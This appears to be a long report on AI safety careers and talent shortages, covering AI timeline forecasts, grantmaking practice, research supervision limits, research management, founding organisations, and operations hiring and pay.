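Daniel Kokotajlo chose an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and a threshold of 20. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Input changed | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Threshold of 32 | September 2028 |
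| Doubling time of 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Uplift today of 4 | September 2027 |
| Uplift today of 1.2 | May 2029 |

Today's uplift matters most here, and the evidence on it conflicts. METR measured an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, but thought this was too low because people who found AI useful were less likely to join the study. Anthropic's staff estimated 4 in an April survey, which is probably too high. Kokotajlo's figure of 2 reflects how much he trusts each source.

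The group's full model is a simulation that runs many times with different values for the uncertain inputs. It includes a feedback loop in which AI speeds up research, which brings better AI sooner. The forecasters can base it on uplift, on METR's time horizons or on the leading AI company's revenue. For the revenue version, they relate revenue to an index of AI ability from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the index.

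*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also describes corrections to the forecasting model. The model had assumed that AI was not yet speeding up AI research, because that was easier to simulate. As this became false, the assumption would have made the predicted date of the Automated Coder too early. The model had also ignored the time a company needs to train a new AI before it benefits from a better algorithm. Adding training runs slowed the predicted progress after coding is automated, and it also lets the group predict the effect of policies that restrict computing power.

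A computer scientist is useful for finding mistakes like these, which do not crash the program and may look reasonable on a chart. Finding them requires knowing how companies train models as well as how to write a simulation.

The final dates also depend on judgement. Brendan Halstead thought the model was overconfident in giving a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, so he lowered it to 60%. Eli Lifland moved his dates later to allow for undiscovered errors, which he thinks improved an earlier forecast. Kokotajlo's median date was November 2027, Halstead's January 2029 and Lifland's January 2030. Kokotajlo was somewhat reassured that all three versions of the model gave him similar dates. But he chose the inputs for each version, and the group admits that its existing views may have influenced such choices, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

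Forecasters try to be well calibrated, meaning that events they call 70% likely should happen about 70% of the time. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised to 75%. Their group, AI Futures Project, has moved its dates a lot. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than its previous model had. By April, according to its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo had moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028.

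The biggest surprise came in the autumn, when METR, in its review of Anthropic, estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

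They then kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate. In those simulations, the median date for AI that can replace the best human AI researchers was February 2027. Simpler methods gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. All the forecasters now think such AI will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. METR's report was the biggest reason for the change, although its margin of error was wide and outsiders cannot see most of its evidence. Funders and job-seekers should therefore plan for a range of dates.

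AI may take over some of this work too. For *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) collected comments from about five people who know the field, and one wrote that AIs are already superhuman at forecasting. If that is right, strategy researchers will contribute more by choosing useful questions and explaining clearly how the answers should change a decision.

### A grant from application to decision

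Funders already use forecasts in this way. In a May 2026 hiring appeal, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient Giving, explained that his colleagues had come to expect advanced AI sooner, so they closed a public call for proposals and spent more time finding founders for projects they thought were missing.

Public calls still bring in many applications. In autumn 2026, Astralis Foundation offered about $10 million through *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* for work on how countries other than the US and China can help make AI safe. The first application was meant to take less than an hour. Astralis expected to reply within four weeks and decide within eight, and most grants would be between $100,000 and $2 million.

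80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* describes how a grantmaker would assess a hypothetical request from two engineers for $600,000. The engineers want to design equipment that a neutral country could use to check whether the US and China were keeping an agreement to limit AI training. The guide discloses that Coefficient is 80,000 Hours' main funder and used to employ the guide's writer.

One grantmaker first looks for the quickest reason to reject a proposal, so that weak applicants do not wait for nothing. In this case, the reason might be that the equipment needs access neither government would allow. If the idea survives, he finds out whether anyone has tried it before and whether other funders had good reasons to reject it. Applicants have an incentive to exaggerate, so he also speaks to their former colleagues and independent experts. Experts often disagree, so he has to know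 enough to decide whom to believe. Cost-effectiveness calculations help with small parts of the decision, such as estimating the chance that a bill will pass, but most of it depends on judgement.

The grantmaker might then propose $200,000 for a prototype and the rest if the prototype works. Senior staff or the donor usually have to approve the grant. They know less about the project, so the grantmaker has to explain in the written recommendation what the decision depends on and how strong the evidence is. After approval, the grantmaker checks in with the engineers, perhaps every two weeks or only once a year.

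Grantmakers also start projects themselves. While at Coefficient Giving, Julian Hazell suggested that IAPS, then mainly a research group, launch a fellowship in practical policy skills, and his advice and grant persuaded it to. Coefficient has since opened a wider call for founders, *Project Tailwind*, which offers up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*.

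Some funders rely on part-time evaluators and an algorithm. Mowshowitz's *Introducing Lightcone Commons* describes a platform on which each evaluator draws a curve for each applicant, showing how much they value each extra dollar given to it. The evaluators then take turns giving money to the applicant whose next dollar they value most. An evaluator might value the first $100,000 for a new group at 10 points a dollar and the next $100,000 at 4, while valuing money for an established group at 6. The new group would get its first $100,000 before the established group got anything from that evaluator, and the established group would come next.

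Evaluators on the platform earn 2% of the money they direct, so one who directs $2 million receives $40,000. Coefficient did not state a salary in its appeal for full-time grantmakers. Programmers can also help by building tools for funders. *We're building grantmaking.ai* announces a public database of AI safety projects that need money, with a $1 million round of small grants to test it.

### Whether the field is short of grantmakers

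Hazell, who now works at Astralis, has estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide work as AI safety grantmakers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports his figure and adds that Longview Philanthropy went from 4 grantmakers to 10 in a year and that Coefficient's technical AI safety team tripled.

Funding has grown quickly too. Coefficient gave more than $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and plans to spend over $1 billion in 2026, or about $17 million to $33 million for each person in Hazell's estimate. Longview directed more than $60 million in 2025, and the total on its website rose by $177 million in the first half of 2026, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. Muehlhauser expected a new grantmaker at Coefficient to direct more than $30 million in the first year. He wrote that Coefficient routinely hires fewer people than it planned and had extended its May deadline because too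 few people had applied.

One reader who had worked as a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) doubted that a shortage of staff was the real limit. He named five organisations, including METR and MATS, that he thought could each use another $10 million well. SFF's temporary staff direct millions of dollars after a month or two of investigation, and he asked why Coefficient could not do the same.

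Muehlhauser replied that some of these organisations wanted other donors, while others could use more money but not well enough to meet Coefficient's standard. He also expected new staff to spend most of their time on strategy and on creating projects, which takes much longer than answering applications. Quick decisions also leave less time to investigate. Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, wrote that even after working well beyond the hours SFF required, he could not seriously investigate every promising application. Coefficient's shortage therefore comes partly from how carefully it wants to choose, and it could spend faster if it accepted more mistakes.

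Future demand for grantmakers also depends on AI companies' share prices. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could give $37 billion to $100 billion a year to all causes once both companies go public. Anthropic has now gone public. One of the people Chen consulted asked Claude how likely leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years, and Claude's estimate was 10%.

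### How senior a grantmaker has to be

80,000 Hours has long treated grantmaking as a later career step. It used to advise people to first become excellent generalists in a field, for example by working up to a management job at an AI company. Grantmakers have described an easier route. Hazell joined Coefficient straight after graduate school, and Jake Mendel, who works on its technical grants, wrote that even junior grantmakers could help develop the organization's strategy.

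Hazell has also argued the opposite. When a reader asked why funders did not hire more of the bright young people who apply, he answered that funders needed relatively senior people, perhaps with six or more years of experience. Muehlhauser partly disagreed, saying that specialist jobs, such as those for experts on information security or China, do require years of experience, but that generalist jobs often suit new graduates. He named four people, including Hazell, whom his team had hired early in their careers and who were directing large sums within 18 months.

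Another reader pointed out that all four had studied at Harvard or Oxford. Muehlhauser also named them because they did well, so they don't show how often junior hires succeed. Coefficient can take on only so many beginners before it needs more managers. A new graduate has a real but small chance of being hired, and needs to know a lot about AI safety to compete.

The newer 80,000 Hours guide still warns that even entry-level jobs are hard to get, and recommends first doing other work in the field. Research management, cybersecurity and startup investing all give relevant experience. Having hired people who went on to do well is also a good sign, because it suggests sound judgement of others. Job applicants can practise by reading the published decisions of Effective Altruism Funds and writing down what they would have asked each grant applicant. Publishing their own evaluations could help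 them get noticed. Working grantmakers can seldom publish their reasoning, and may struggle to show employers outside AI safety their skills.

### Funding advocacy without having done it

Critics object that many people who fund AI policy have little advocacy experience. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* includes a reply from a governance grantmaker who had also entered the job early. The grantmaker argued that experienced advocates are scarce and may do more good by staying in advocacy. They also thought that advocacy experience teaches less than people expect, because policy results come slowly and are hard to interpret. Advocates often disagree about which of their own actions worked.

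The point about scarcity is reasonable, but the one about feedback is weaker than it seems. It may take decades to find out whether a law reduced existential risk, but an advocate learns much sooner whether a legislator's staff will take a meeting, how long it takes to get an amendment into a bill, and what a campaign costs. A funder needs this knowledge to tell whether a team can carry out its plan. 80,000 Hours' writer often heard grantmakers say that an applicant would not come across well on Capitol Hill, and someone who has worked there can judge that better.

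Slow feedback also limits what grantmakers can learn from their own decisions. Yet in his appeal, Muehlhauser presents more than a decade of watching what grants achieved as one of Coefficient's strengths. That experience may be more useful for funding training programmes, where a funder can count how many graduates find jobs in the field, than for funding advocacy. Funders can ask experienced advocates for advice, but when they disagree, an inexperienced grantmaker has little basis for choosing between them. Slow feedback is therefore a reason to hire some beginners for their judgement and commitment, but a team that funds advocacy still needs at least one person who has worked in advocacy.

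## Research managers, heads of organisations and founders

More grant money does not automatically create more research jobs, because someone has to supervise the new staff. The people MATS Research interviewed in late 2025 described a shortage of senior researchers who can do this. Each one can guide only a few juniors before the quality of the work drops, so organisations mostly hire people who need little guidance. Juniors who aren't hired then can't get the experience they need to work independently.

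### How supervision limits growth

Suppose a senior researcher has six hours a week for supervision. If a recent graduate needs two hours each week and an experienced researcher needs half an hour, the senior researcher can supervise three graduates or 12 experienced people. The employer therefore has good reason to wait for experienced applicants, even if the graduates would be excellent after a year.

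In a hypothetical field, 100 supervisors have three juniors each. Every year 10% of the juniors become supervisors, and nobody leaves. After a year there are 130 supervisors, with room for 390 juniors. Since 270 juniors remain, there are 120 openings. If 1,000 good people apply, 880 will not get a place, and even unlimited money would not add more openings.

The field's annual growth rate is the number of juniors per supervisor multiplied by the share of juniors who become supervisors each year, here 3 × 10% = 30%. If someone else took over enough of the supervisors' work that each could guide four juniors, growth would be 40%, and a field that started with 100 supervisors would have 200 openings.

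Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, reported in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) that applications for MATS fellowships were growing 1.8-fold a year, while the number of researchers working in the field was growing only 1.25-fold. After three years at those rates, there would be about three times as many applicants for each working researcher. Kidd wants the field to grow 10 to 100 times larger in eight years, which would take annual growth of 33% to 78%. Growth of 25% a year would make it only six times larger.

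Applications to mentor MATS fellows were growing even faster, 2.2-fold a year. MATS therefore doesn't seem to lack volunteers to guide someone for a few months, though some may not be good at it. The shortage is probably worse for permanent jobs, where a supervisor is responsible for someone's work for years.

In *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn, who had just founded Apollo Research, doubted that a lack of mentors should hold the field back. He thought many fairly junior people would already make good mentors, especially those who had managed staff elsewhere. He guessed that there were twice as many capable people as jobs, counting only those who could contribute within a month, and up to 20 times as many, including those who needed half a year and decent mentoring. So by his estimate, most of the unused talent needed supervision. He based these figures on his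 impressions of who was getting rejected, and admitted that as a founder he was biased.

AI agents may make the problem worse, because a senior researcher who can give routine work to an agent has less reason to spend two hours a week training a junior.

### Iterators, Connectors and Amplifiers

In early 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 people for MATS, including senior researchers, heads of organisations and funders. They sorted the people these organisations need into three types.

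| Type | Main strength | How people develop it |
|---|---|---|
| Iterator | Runs experiments quickly and learns from each one | By doing many experiments on a set problem, with support from other researchers |
| Connector | Has original ideas that link theory with experiments | By reading widely and debating with experts for a long time |
| Amplifier | Manages people and projects and communicates well, with enough technical knowledge to help with research | Mostly through ordinary professional experience, plus time spent learning about the field |

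Most research engineers are closest to Iterators. Evan Hubinger, who planned the *Sleeper Agents* experiment, was one of the report's examples of a Connector.

Safety teams at AI companies wanted Iterators most, because they had a long backlog of experiments. Organisations with fewer than 10 staff also wanted Iterators most, because the founder was usually a Connector who needed people to test an idea, not a second person with a competing one. Organisations with 10 to 30 staff wanted Amplifiers most, and the need became strong at around 20 staff, when the founders could no longer manage everyone themselves. Several of these employers had noticed that people with a strong research vision were often bad at compromising, so they looked for social skills first.

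By late 2025 employers still wanted Iterators most, but a majority of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over routine experiments. Demand for Amplifiers was also growing, particularly in governance. John Teichman, who conducted the later interviews, commented that AI companies were looking for Iterators with exceptional research taste, or for people who were partly Connectors.

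MATS had not formally checked how well its 2024 findings held up, and the people it interviewed that year disagreed about future needs. The prediction about Connectors is therefore uncertain, though it fits the evidence that coding agents are better at running experiments than at choosing them.

### What a research manager does

Research management is a typical job for an Amplifier. A research manager keeps researchers' projects on course without necessarily deciding what they study. At MATS, each fellow has a mentor for the research itself. According to *Advice for budding research managers coaches after 6 months*, the fellow and mentor meet for 30 minutes a week by default, and the research manager helps with everything else, including missed goals, arguments between colleagues, career plans and poor sleep.

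Cameron Holmes, who managed research for MATS in London in 2025, describes the work in *About my Job*. Holmes met each fellow for about half an hour a week and spent roughly another hour on follow-up, such as commenting on drafts, preparing notes for the mentor and arranging access to computing power. For six fellows, that comes to about nine hours a week. Managers also run events, improve MATS's own systems and help mentors plan. Holmes also set up the catering and looked for a new office, and later managed other managers.

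Research managers' workloads vary. MATS's *Senior Research Manager* (2025) describes teams of three or four managers who together support 20 to 64 fellows. *Research Manager, AI Governance* (2026) advertises a part-time job, open to people early in their careers, in which one manager supports 8 to 14 fellows.

A manager can often improve a project without knowing its technical details. Suppose a fellow plans to spend two weeks testing whether a monitoring program catches deliberately faulty code. The manager asks what the fellow would do if the program caught 90% of the cases, and what they would do if it caught 10%. If the answer is the same, the result wouldn't change the project, and the fellow should plan a different experiment. Holmes found it harder to challenge fellows in this way than to support them, but warned that a manager who defers too much early on can let a fellow waste time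 on uninformative experiments.

80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) recommends research management to project managers, people managers and executive coaches, and points out that great research managers often don't need to be great researchers. MATS has put more weight on technical knowledge. In an earlier recruitment post, its managers wrote that being friendly and supportive was not enough without a technical background, and that many people in the job had advanced degrees in subjects such as computer science or physics.

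MATS's *Research Manager* (2026) has broader requirements. Applicants need a bachelor's degree in science, technology or social science, or equivalent experience, and two to five years in some combination of management, research, policy and mentoring. A PhD helps but is not required. The manager has to understand the research well enough to ask useful questions about it, which takes less skill than producing it.

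MATS offers research managers $130,000 to $180,000 in Berkeley and £85,000 to £130,000 in London. Exceptional applicants can start in a senior job that pays up to $200,000 in Berkeley or £150,000 in London. Even the top Berkeley salary is far below the $286,000 minimum that METR pays research staff in the same city. According to 80,000 Hours, the jobs are hard to fill because they require some familiarity with AI safety research as well as social skills and management experience. People who care about AI safety also tend to prefer doing research themselves, and the higher pay is another reason to choose it.

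Fellows at MATS estimate that research management helps them get 18% more done. Daniel Filan, a senior research manager there, multiplied this by six fellows and concluded that one manager might add about as much as one extra fellow. He thought it plausible but not obvious that the estimate was accurate. Fellows have to guess how they would have done without a manager, and nobody has compared them with a similar group that had none.

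### What an engineering lead already has

Holmes had spent ten years as a technical product manager in financial services. Someone who leads a software team has usually done much of the same work, such as holding weekly one-to-one meetings, dividing a large project into tasks and noticing when a colleague is stuck. MATS invites applications from engineering project managers. Its research managers can specialise in engineering, which means helping fellows become better research engineers and building internal tools. Its 2025 advertisement for senior managers required three years of management and two years in a technical industry, but no research experience.

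An engineering lead who becomes a research manager has to get used to more uncertain projects. A software team normally knows what the finished product should do, whereas a research idea may be wrong. A fellow who finds that out in the second week has done well, even though the rest of the plan is now useless. A research manager also has less authority than an engineering lead, because the mentor guides the research and the fellow does not work for the manager.

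The biggest gap is usually knowledge of the field. When a reader asked what applicants should check about themselves first, Holmes chose a broad understanding of current research and an interest in keeping up with it. A lead who plans projects well but does not know that another group ran the same experiment last month cannot warn the fellow about it.

People can test whether research management suits them before leaving their current job. *Advice for budding research managers* recommends mentoring part-time on Algoverse's AI Research Program, which provides training and has separate technical experts. Its author applied to MATS without immediate success but received an offer three months later.

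Researchers can also try management for a few months. *Why AI safety researchers should consider a contract* (2026) recommends that people who have published a paper as first author take a three-month contract overseeing five groups, each with a mentor and three or four fellows. They would see five groups succeed or fail in the time it takes to work in one, and meet five potential employers. Their own research would stop during the contract. The post focuses on the advantages by design.

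### Who leads the organisations

The 80,000 Hours job board data include 349 leadership postings from 142 organisations of all types. These are jobs with words such as "chief", "head", "director" or "founder" in the title, excluding assistants. The skills they list are very different from those on the board as a whole.

| Main skill | Leadership postings | All postings |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 52.4% | 14% |
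| Operations | 35.5% | 19.2% |
| Policy | 33.8% | 24.4% |
| Strategy | 27.2% | 12.2% (since June 2024) |
| Research | 8.6% | 43% |
| Software engineering | 2.9% | 20.7% |

The shares for operations and strategy are approximate because the board changed its tags in mid-2024. Only about 30 of the 349 postings had research as a main skill, and about 10 had software engineering.

Yet many people who run AI safety nonprofits are current or former researchers. Kidd's examples include Beth Barnes of METR, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research and Hobbhahn. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also suggests a significant share of nonprofit leaders have a research background, although nobody has counted them.

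Part of the explanation is that a researcher who starts an organisation to pursue an idea becomes its head without the job being advertised. The organisation advertises later, when it needs someone to run operations or policy, which requires different skills. At Apollo Research, for example, Hobbhahn is chief executive, and other people run operations, governance and research. The 349 postings also include directors of departments in companies and governments, so few of them may be for the top job at a research nonprofit.

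The tags also leave out skills that employers take for granted. Nearly half of the leadership postings are not tagged with management as a main skill, though most directors surely manage people. The data are good evidence that organisations want managers for the leadership jobs they advertise, but not that a head of research needs no research experience.

It is less clear whether the field has too few leaders. 80,000 Hours describes two surveys, one of them its own, which found that organisations struggled most to fill senior management and operations jobs, including chiefs of staff and heads of operations. Zurek found no systematic data, but she has heard of a few organisations that spent a long time looking for a leader. She points out that a shortage could be hard to see, because a researcher may take the job out of duty when nobody else will. Leading a nonprofit also brings little more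 pay or status than research does, so good researchers have few selfish reasons to volunteer.

In January 2026, 80,000 Hours suggested that someone who had managed and expanded a team of more than 30 could make a big difference at a leading organisation even without much experience of AI. Its longer career guide, however, advises most such people to learn about AI safety first. One expert quoted in the guide would accept several fewer years of management experience in a candidate who could make strategic decisions on the leaders' behalf. This preference favours promotion from within, and gives a junior employee who understands the organisation's aims a chance against an outside executive.

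### Starting an organisation

Hobbhahn agreed in 2023 that joining an existing organisation is normally wiser than founding one, but he thought AI safety was an exception because existing employers were not growing fast enough to use the available people. He thought founders could start without a brilliant new research agenda and spend a year repeating or extending other groups' work while they learned. They could also begin with two to five people for six months and disband if it went badly.

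He also argued that failures would do little harm, because many of the staff would otherwise have had no job in the field. This argument is convincing for people whom every employer has rejected. It is weaker for a senior researcher who already supervises three juniors, since the field gains no supervisor when that researcher leaves to found an organisation. A manager from outside the field who starts an organisation with a capable but overlooked researcher does add capacity.

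Apollo, which came out of MATS, shows how much a founder's job can change. It began as a small research group under a fiscal sponsor, an established organisation that handles a new project's legal and financial affairs. In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a social purpose written into its charter. It set up a separate product team, which started with software to monitor AI agents. It has since opened an office in San Francisco, and Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes plans to hire more people in research, policy and national security. In September Hobbhahn testified to the US Senate.

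Selling products gives Apollo a source of income besides donations, but it could make the organisation less independent than METR, which takes no money from the big AI companies. Hobbhahn himself warned founders in 2023 that investors eventually want a product, and that founders whose goals differ from their investors' will end up in conflict with them. Apollo says it has added governance rules to protect its mission.

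Incubators such as Seldon Lab, Halcyon Futures and Catalyze Impact help people start organisations. Catalyze Impact presented a cohort of 11 organisations that included Wiser Human, whose two founders have backgrounds in risk management, software engineering and AI safety research.

MATS, best known for its research fellowships, opened a track for founders in autumn 2026. MATS's *Founding and Field-Building* explains that there are more promising ideas than people to lead them. Some fellows start organisations, while others run projects or help existing groups grow. In one stream, fellows choose a project in the first week or two, spend the rest of the programme carrying it out, and meet their mentor for half an hour at least twice a week. Another stream, for companies that build tools to make AI more secure and trustworthy, looks for people who have been founding engineers or worked in security.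 Fellows in the first cohort received $5,000 a month plus housing, meals and a computing budget. The cohort was due to finish on 4 December, so it is too early to tell whether its projects will last.

Programmers without a research record may still struggle to get support. Incubators and funders look for credibility, which people in AI safety mostly earn through research. One engineer finished a MATS fellowship in 2024, went through the Catalyze incubator and tried to build a platform on which AI agents would run safety experiments. The company raised $125,000 and spent more than half of it on computing and contractors. Two co-founders left, one after the other, and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, made an early version of the software redundant. Coefficient Giving considered a $1 million budget for a related project but turned it down in April 2026, citing a lack of research experience.

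Nobody knows how typical this is. MATS reports that 10% of its 527 alumni, or about 53 people, have co-founded AI safety startups that are still active, and that alumni have started more than 30 initiatives. MATS does not report how many have closed, so we can't calculate a survival rate from these figures. Zurek guesses that the whole field gains a few tens of organisations a year, that fewer survive, and that perhaps only a handful achieve much. She found no solid evidence that founders are scarce, and no incubator that had published data on whether it struggles to find them.

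Muehlhauser considers founders a bottleneck, but in a footnote to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* he adds that grantmakers can find more of them by spending more time looking. Much of Coefficient's success in creating large new organisations has come from people outside its immediate networks. If that continues, some of the apparent shortage of founders is due to having too few people to search for them.

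## Operations staff, programme managers and chiefs of staff

A new organisation needs operations staff to rent an office, hire people and pay them. Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* lists contracts, salaries, internal guides and the shared mailbox among their tasks. As an organisation grows, they also run hiring rounds and choose the systems a larger team will need. Programme managers run fellowships, courses and conferences. They find mentors, select applicants and deal with problems on the day.

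A chief of staff works for one leader and takes on whatever that leader has no time for. *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* (2026) includes two people who did the job quite differently. Matt Handzel worked for Jeff Alstott, who was starting an organisation, and spent more time on recruiting than on anything else. He wrote job descriptions, built the system that handles applications and contacted possible candidates. Eliana Du worked for the head of the team at Constellation that hosts events and visitors. She helped with emails and the search for a chief executive, and made a worksheet for people about to join AI companies.

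An applicant can infer little about a chief of staff role from its title alone. Mark Aiken, who has worked in recruitment and HR policy, has seen chiefs of staff who helped to set strategy and others who were essentially administrative assistants. He said this in a discussion of *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026).

### Hard ops and soft ops

People in the field divide operations into "hard ops" and "soft ops". Hard ops covers finance, law and human resources. Kairos and Constellation think an experienced professional can usually do these jobs without knowing anything about AI safety. Soft ops covers programme management, talent management (finding good people and steering them towards suitable jobs) and most generalist work. For soft ops, both want people with "context", the field's word for knowledge of its ideas, organisations and disagreements.

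An accountant can prepare an AI safety nonprofit's accounts in much the same way as any other charity's, but a programme manager who doesn't know the field can run a fellowship smoothly and still fill it with the wrong people. A manager with 50 places may have to decide whether ten should go to interpretability or to security. That depends on which mentors are good, who is likely to hire the fellows afterwards, and whether the research will still matter in two years.

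Zurek's rule of thumb is that nearly every operations job in a small organisation needs some context, while larger organisations have many jobs that don't. In a team of five, the person who pays the invoices probably also helps choose the next hire.

The human resources staff on a panel that BlueDot Impact organised in May 2026 fit this division. According to BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, Joping Chai came to Apollo Research from outside the AI safety community, after jobs at a consultancy, an online retailer and Singapore's civil service. Yordanos Asmare had spent more than a decade on recruitment and operations for investors, startups and charities before taking charge of people operations at FAR.AI, a research nonprofit. The panel's programme manager, Helena Tran of Constellation, had founded an AI safety group at her university. Both outsiders entered the field through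 hard ops, though three people are weak evidence.

### Where computing skills help

Training programmes and hiring rounds produce information about thousands of applicants a year. Organisations share it in spreadsheets, in a dozen different formats, or ask each other for names. In summer 2026 Bryan Sukidi built Talent Commons at Kairos to replace these methods. Organisations upload data on applicants who have consented, and hiring managers search all of it at once. Sukidi was preparing a pilot with MATS, Constellation and Kairos's own programmes.

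In a project like this, handling the data is probably harder than programming. One fellowship might score applicants from 1 to 5, while another records only whether they reached an interview. Someone has to decide whether a 4 from the first is comparable with an interview at the second, match people who applied under two email addresses, and make sure every copy of a person's record is deleted if they withdraw consent. A coding agent can write the search page quickly, but it is much less able to find out what each organisation meant by its scores.

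Automating the judgement of applicants has gone less well. Zurek found that programme staff are usually very sceptical about letting AI review CVs, except sometimes to reject the most obvious mismatches. A programmer in operations may do more good by automating reminders, scheduling and record-keeping, so that staff have more time to read applications.

Computing power is another practical problem. Kairos and Constellation suggested that a generalist could set up a shared fund for independent safety researchers and work out whether it should have its own cluster. Suppose renting a chip costs $3 an hour, and buying and running one costs $40,000 over three years. Buying becomes cheaper after about 13,300 hours of use, roughly half of the 26,300 hours in three years, so the fund should buy only if researchers would keep the chips busy for more than half the time. Independent researchers tend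 to work in bursts, such as before a deadline, so it would be sensible for an operations person to check their usage records first. If the fund buys, it needs someone to manage accounts, share out time fairly and restart machines that fail.

Technical knowledge can also help recruiters. Kairos and Constellation wanted someone to help two or three small organisations design work tests and find candidates. A recruiter who has debugged training code can tell whether an engineering test resembles the job. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports that experienced applicants complained about interviewers who relied heavily on AI-generated questions, and that one had taken a work test for a different skill from the one in the job description.

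### What the jobs pay

About a year after its founding in mid-2024, Kairos advertised for a "founding generalist" at $90,000 to $150,000, with a $5,000 referral bonus. The same advertisement listed a part-time contractor role on its SPAR programme at $25 to $45 an hour, which could suit someone who wants to try the work. Kairos had earlier offered $80,000 to $130,000 for a head of operations or generalist who would be its third employee. Pay may have risen since Kairos received a large grant in 2026. But $150,000 is only about half of METR's minimum for research staff, so a good programmer may give up a lot of money by choosing operations.

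Senior jobs require a different kind of record. In August 2026 the research organisation Resolution was looking for a chief operating officer to work alongside Geoffrey Irving on strategy, fundraising and internal systems. It had raised $160 million within a couple of months and was approaching 30 staff, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*. Suitable applicants might have grown a research nonprofit from 20 people to 200 or run operations at a frontier AI company. Hardly anyone has done either, and few of those who have also know AI safety well. According to Zurek, employers usually have to choose between junior candidates who share their goals and senior candidates who don't.

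### The case for a shortage

Kairos and Constellation argued in April 2026 that people who can manage, organise and recruit had become harder to find than researchers. They expected more than 20 research fellowships to train 2,000 to 2,500 people that year, compared with about 300 in seven programmes for other kinds of work. They also reported that an advert for a research job often draws dozens of qualified applicants, while one for a non-research job may draw hundreds of applications but only zero to five from people who meet the core requirements.

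The training figures are rough because Kairos and Constellation projected the number of research fellows partly from older data, and their list includes policy fellowships at GovAI and IAPS. The seven other programmes are two startup incubators and programmes for journalism, communications, policy careers in Washington and Brussels, and organisers of university groups. None of them trains people mainly for operations. Kairos and Constellation estimated that field-building programmes lead to only 5 to 10 generalist hires a year.

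By their count, research fellows outnumber the others by about seven or eight to one. On the 80,000 Hours job board, research postings outnumber operations postings by between two and three to one. Training is therefore weighted much more heavily towards research than advertised jobs are. This does not prove a shortage of operations staff because, unlike interpretability researchers, operations managers can learn most of the job in an ordinary company.

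The figure of zero to five applicants needs careful interpretation because Kairos and Constellation did not name the organisations or publish their hiring data. They were also thinking mainly of jobs that require more context than a BlueDot course provides, so the figure does not apply to hard ops. Applicants also had to combine general competence, strong commitment to the mission and meaningful context.

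Few applicants may meet all the requirements for competence, commitment and context. Suppose 400 people apply, of whom 20% are competent enough, 20% are committed enough and 10% have enough context. If these traits are unrelated, only one or two applicants will have all three. Without the context requirement, 16 would qualify. The difference would be smaller in practice because committed people are more likely to have context, but an employer that insists on context can still cause much of its own shortage of candidates.

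Kairos and Constellation had a reason to make the gap they described look large, because they were launching a programme to fill it. As employers, they also have this problem themselves. After receiving its grant, Kairos began hiring for ten jobs in events, support for university groups, incubation and special projects. BlueDot cited two analyses with the same diagnosis when advertising a panel, but it also trains people for the field, and the organisations that make this argument work closely together.

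### The Generator Residency

They launched the Generator Residency, which brought 27 people to Berkeley from mid-June to the end of August 2026. Residents received $6,000 a month, plus housing and travel. They spent the first few weeks meeting people in the field and refining a proposal, then carried out a project with a budget and with advice from experienced staff at organisations such as METR and Redwood Research. Some could continue for another three months.

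Their projects varied widely. Seth Lifland and Jacob Brinton organised a three-day workshop for experienced professionals considering a move into AI safety. Joe Hajj interviewed more than ten managers in the field, who typically get no training for the job, and turned what he learned into workshops on managing people. Dillon Nguyen and Vy Tran helped the AI Futures Project publish a new scenario. They proofread the text, looked for bugs on the website, checked some of the modelling, and wrote programs to track public reactions. Andrew Wei worked on recruiting and strategy at METR.

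At least 15 of the 27 worked on finding, training or placing other people. That is useful preparation for field-building jobs, but hardly anyone seems to have practised finance, contracts or compliance. The residency is therefore more likely to produce programme managers and chiefs of staff than the experienced heads of operations whom Zurek found especially scarce.

Some projects have lasted, including two that cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) listed in November. M3 is a paid fellowship for senior security professionals, and the Longitude DC Intensive introduces technical people to policy work in Washington. Kairos and Constellation hoped that most residents looking for a job would have a full-time one within 12 months of the programme's end. That deadline is August 2027, so it is too early to say whether the residency works as a way into the field. Even then, a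 high employment rate would be hard to interpret, since some residents were already well connected. Nguyen, for instance, was co-president of Stanford's AI alignment group.

A second residency will run from January to April 2027 and pay $8,500 a month, according to New_ Public's *Bulletin Board*. Anyone who can't move to Berkeley for three months has fewer choices. *Concrete generalist projects in AI safety and how to do them* lists Catalyst, a ten-week remote programme for undergraduates, and Gen Stream, a one-week course in London. Early-career generalists who had run into the same gap built Gen Stream, and they warn that a cohort may not run if too few suitable people apply. SPAR has also added a category for generalist projects.

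### What employers said about hiring

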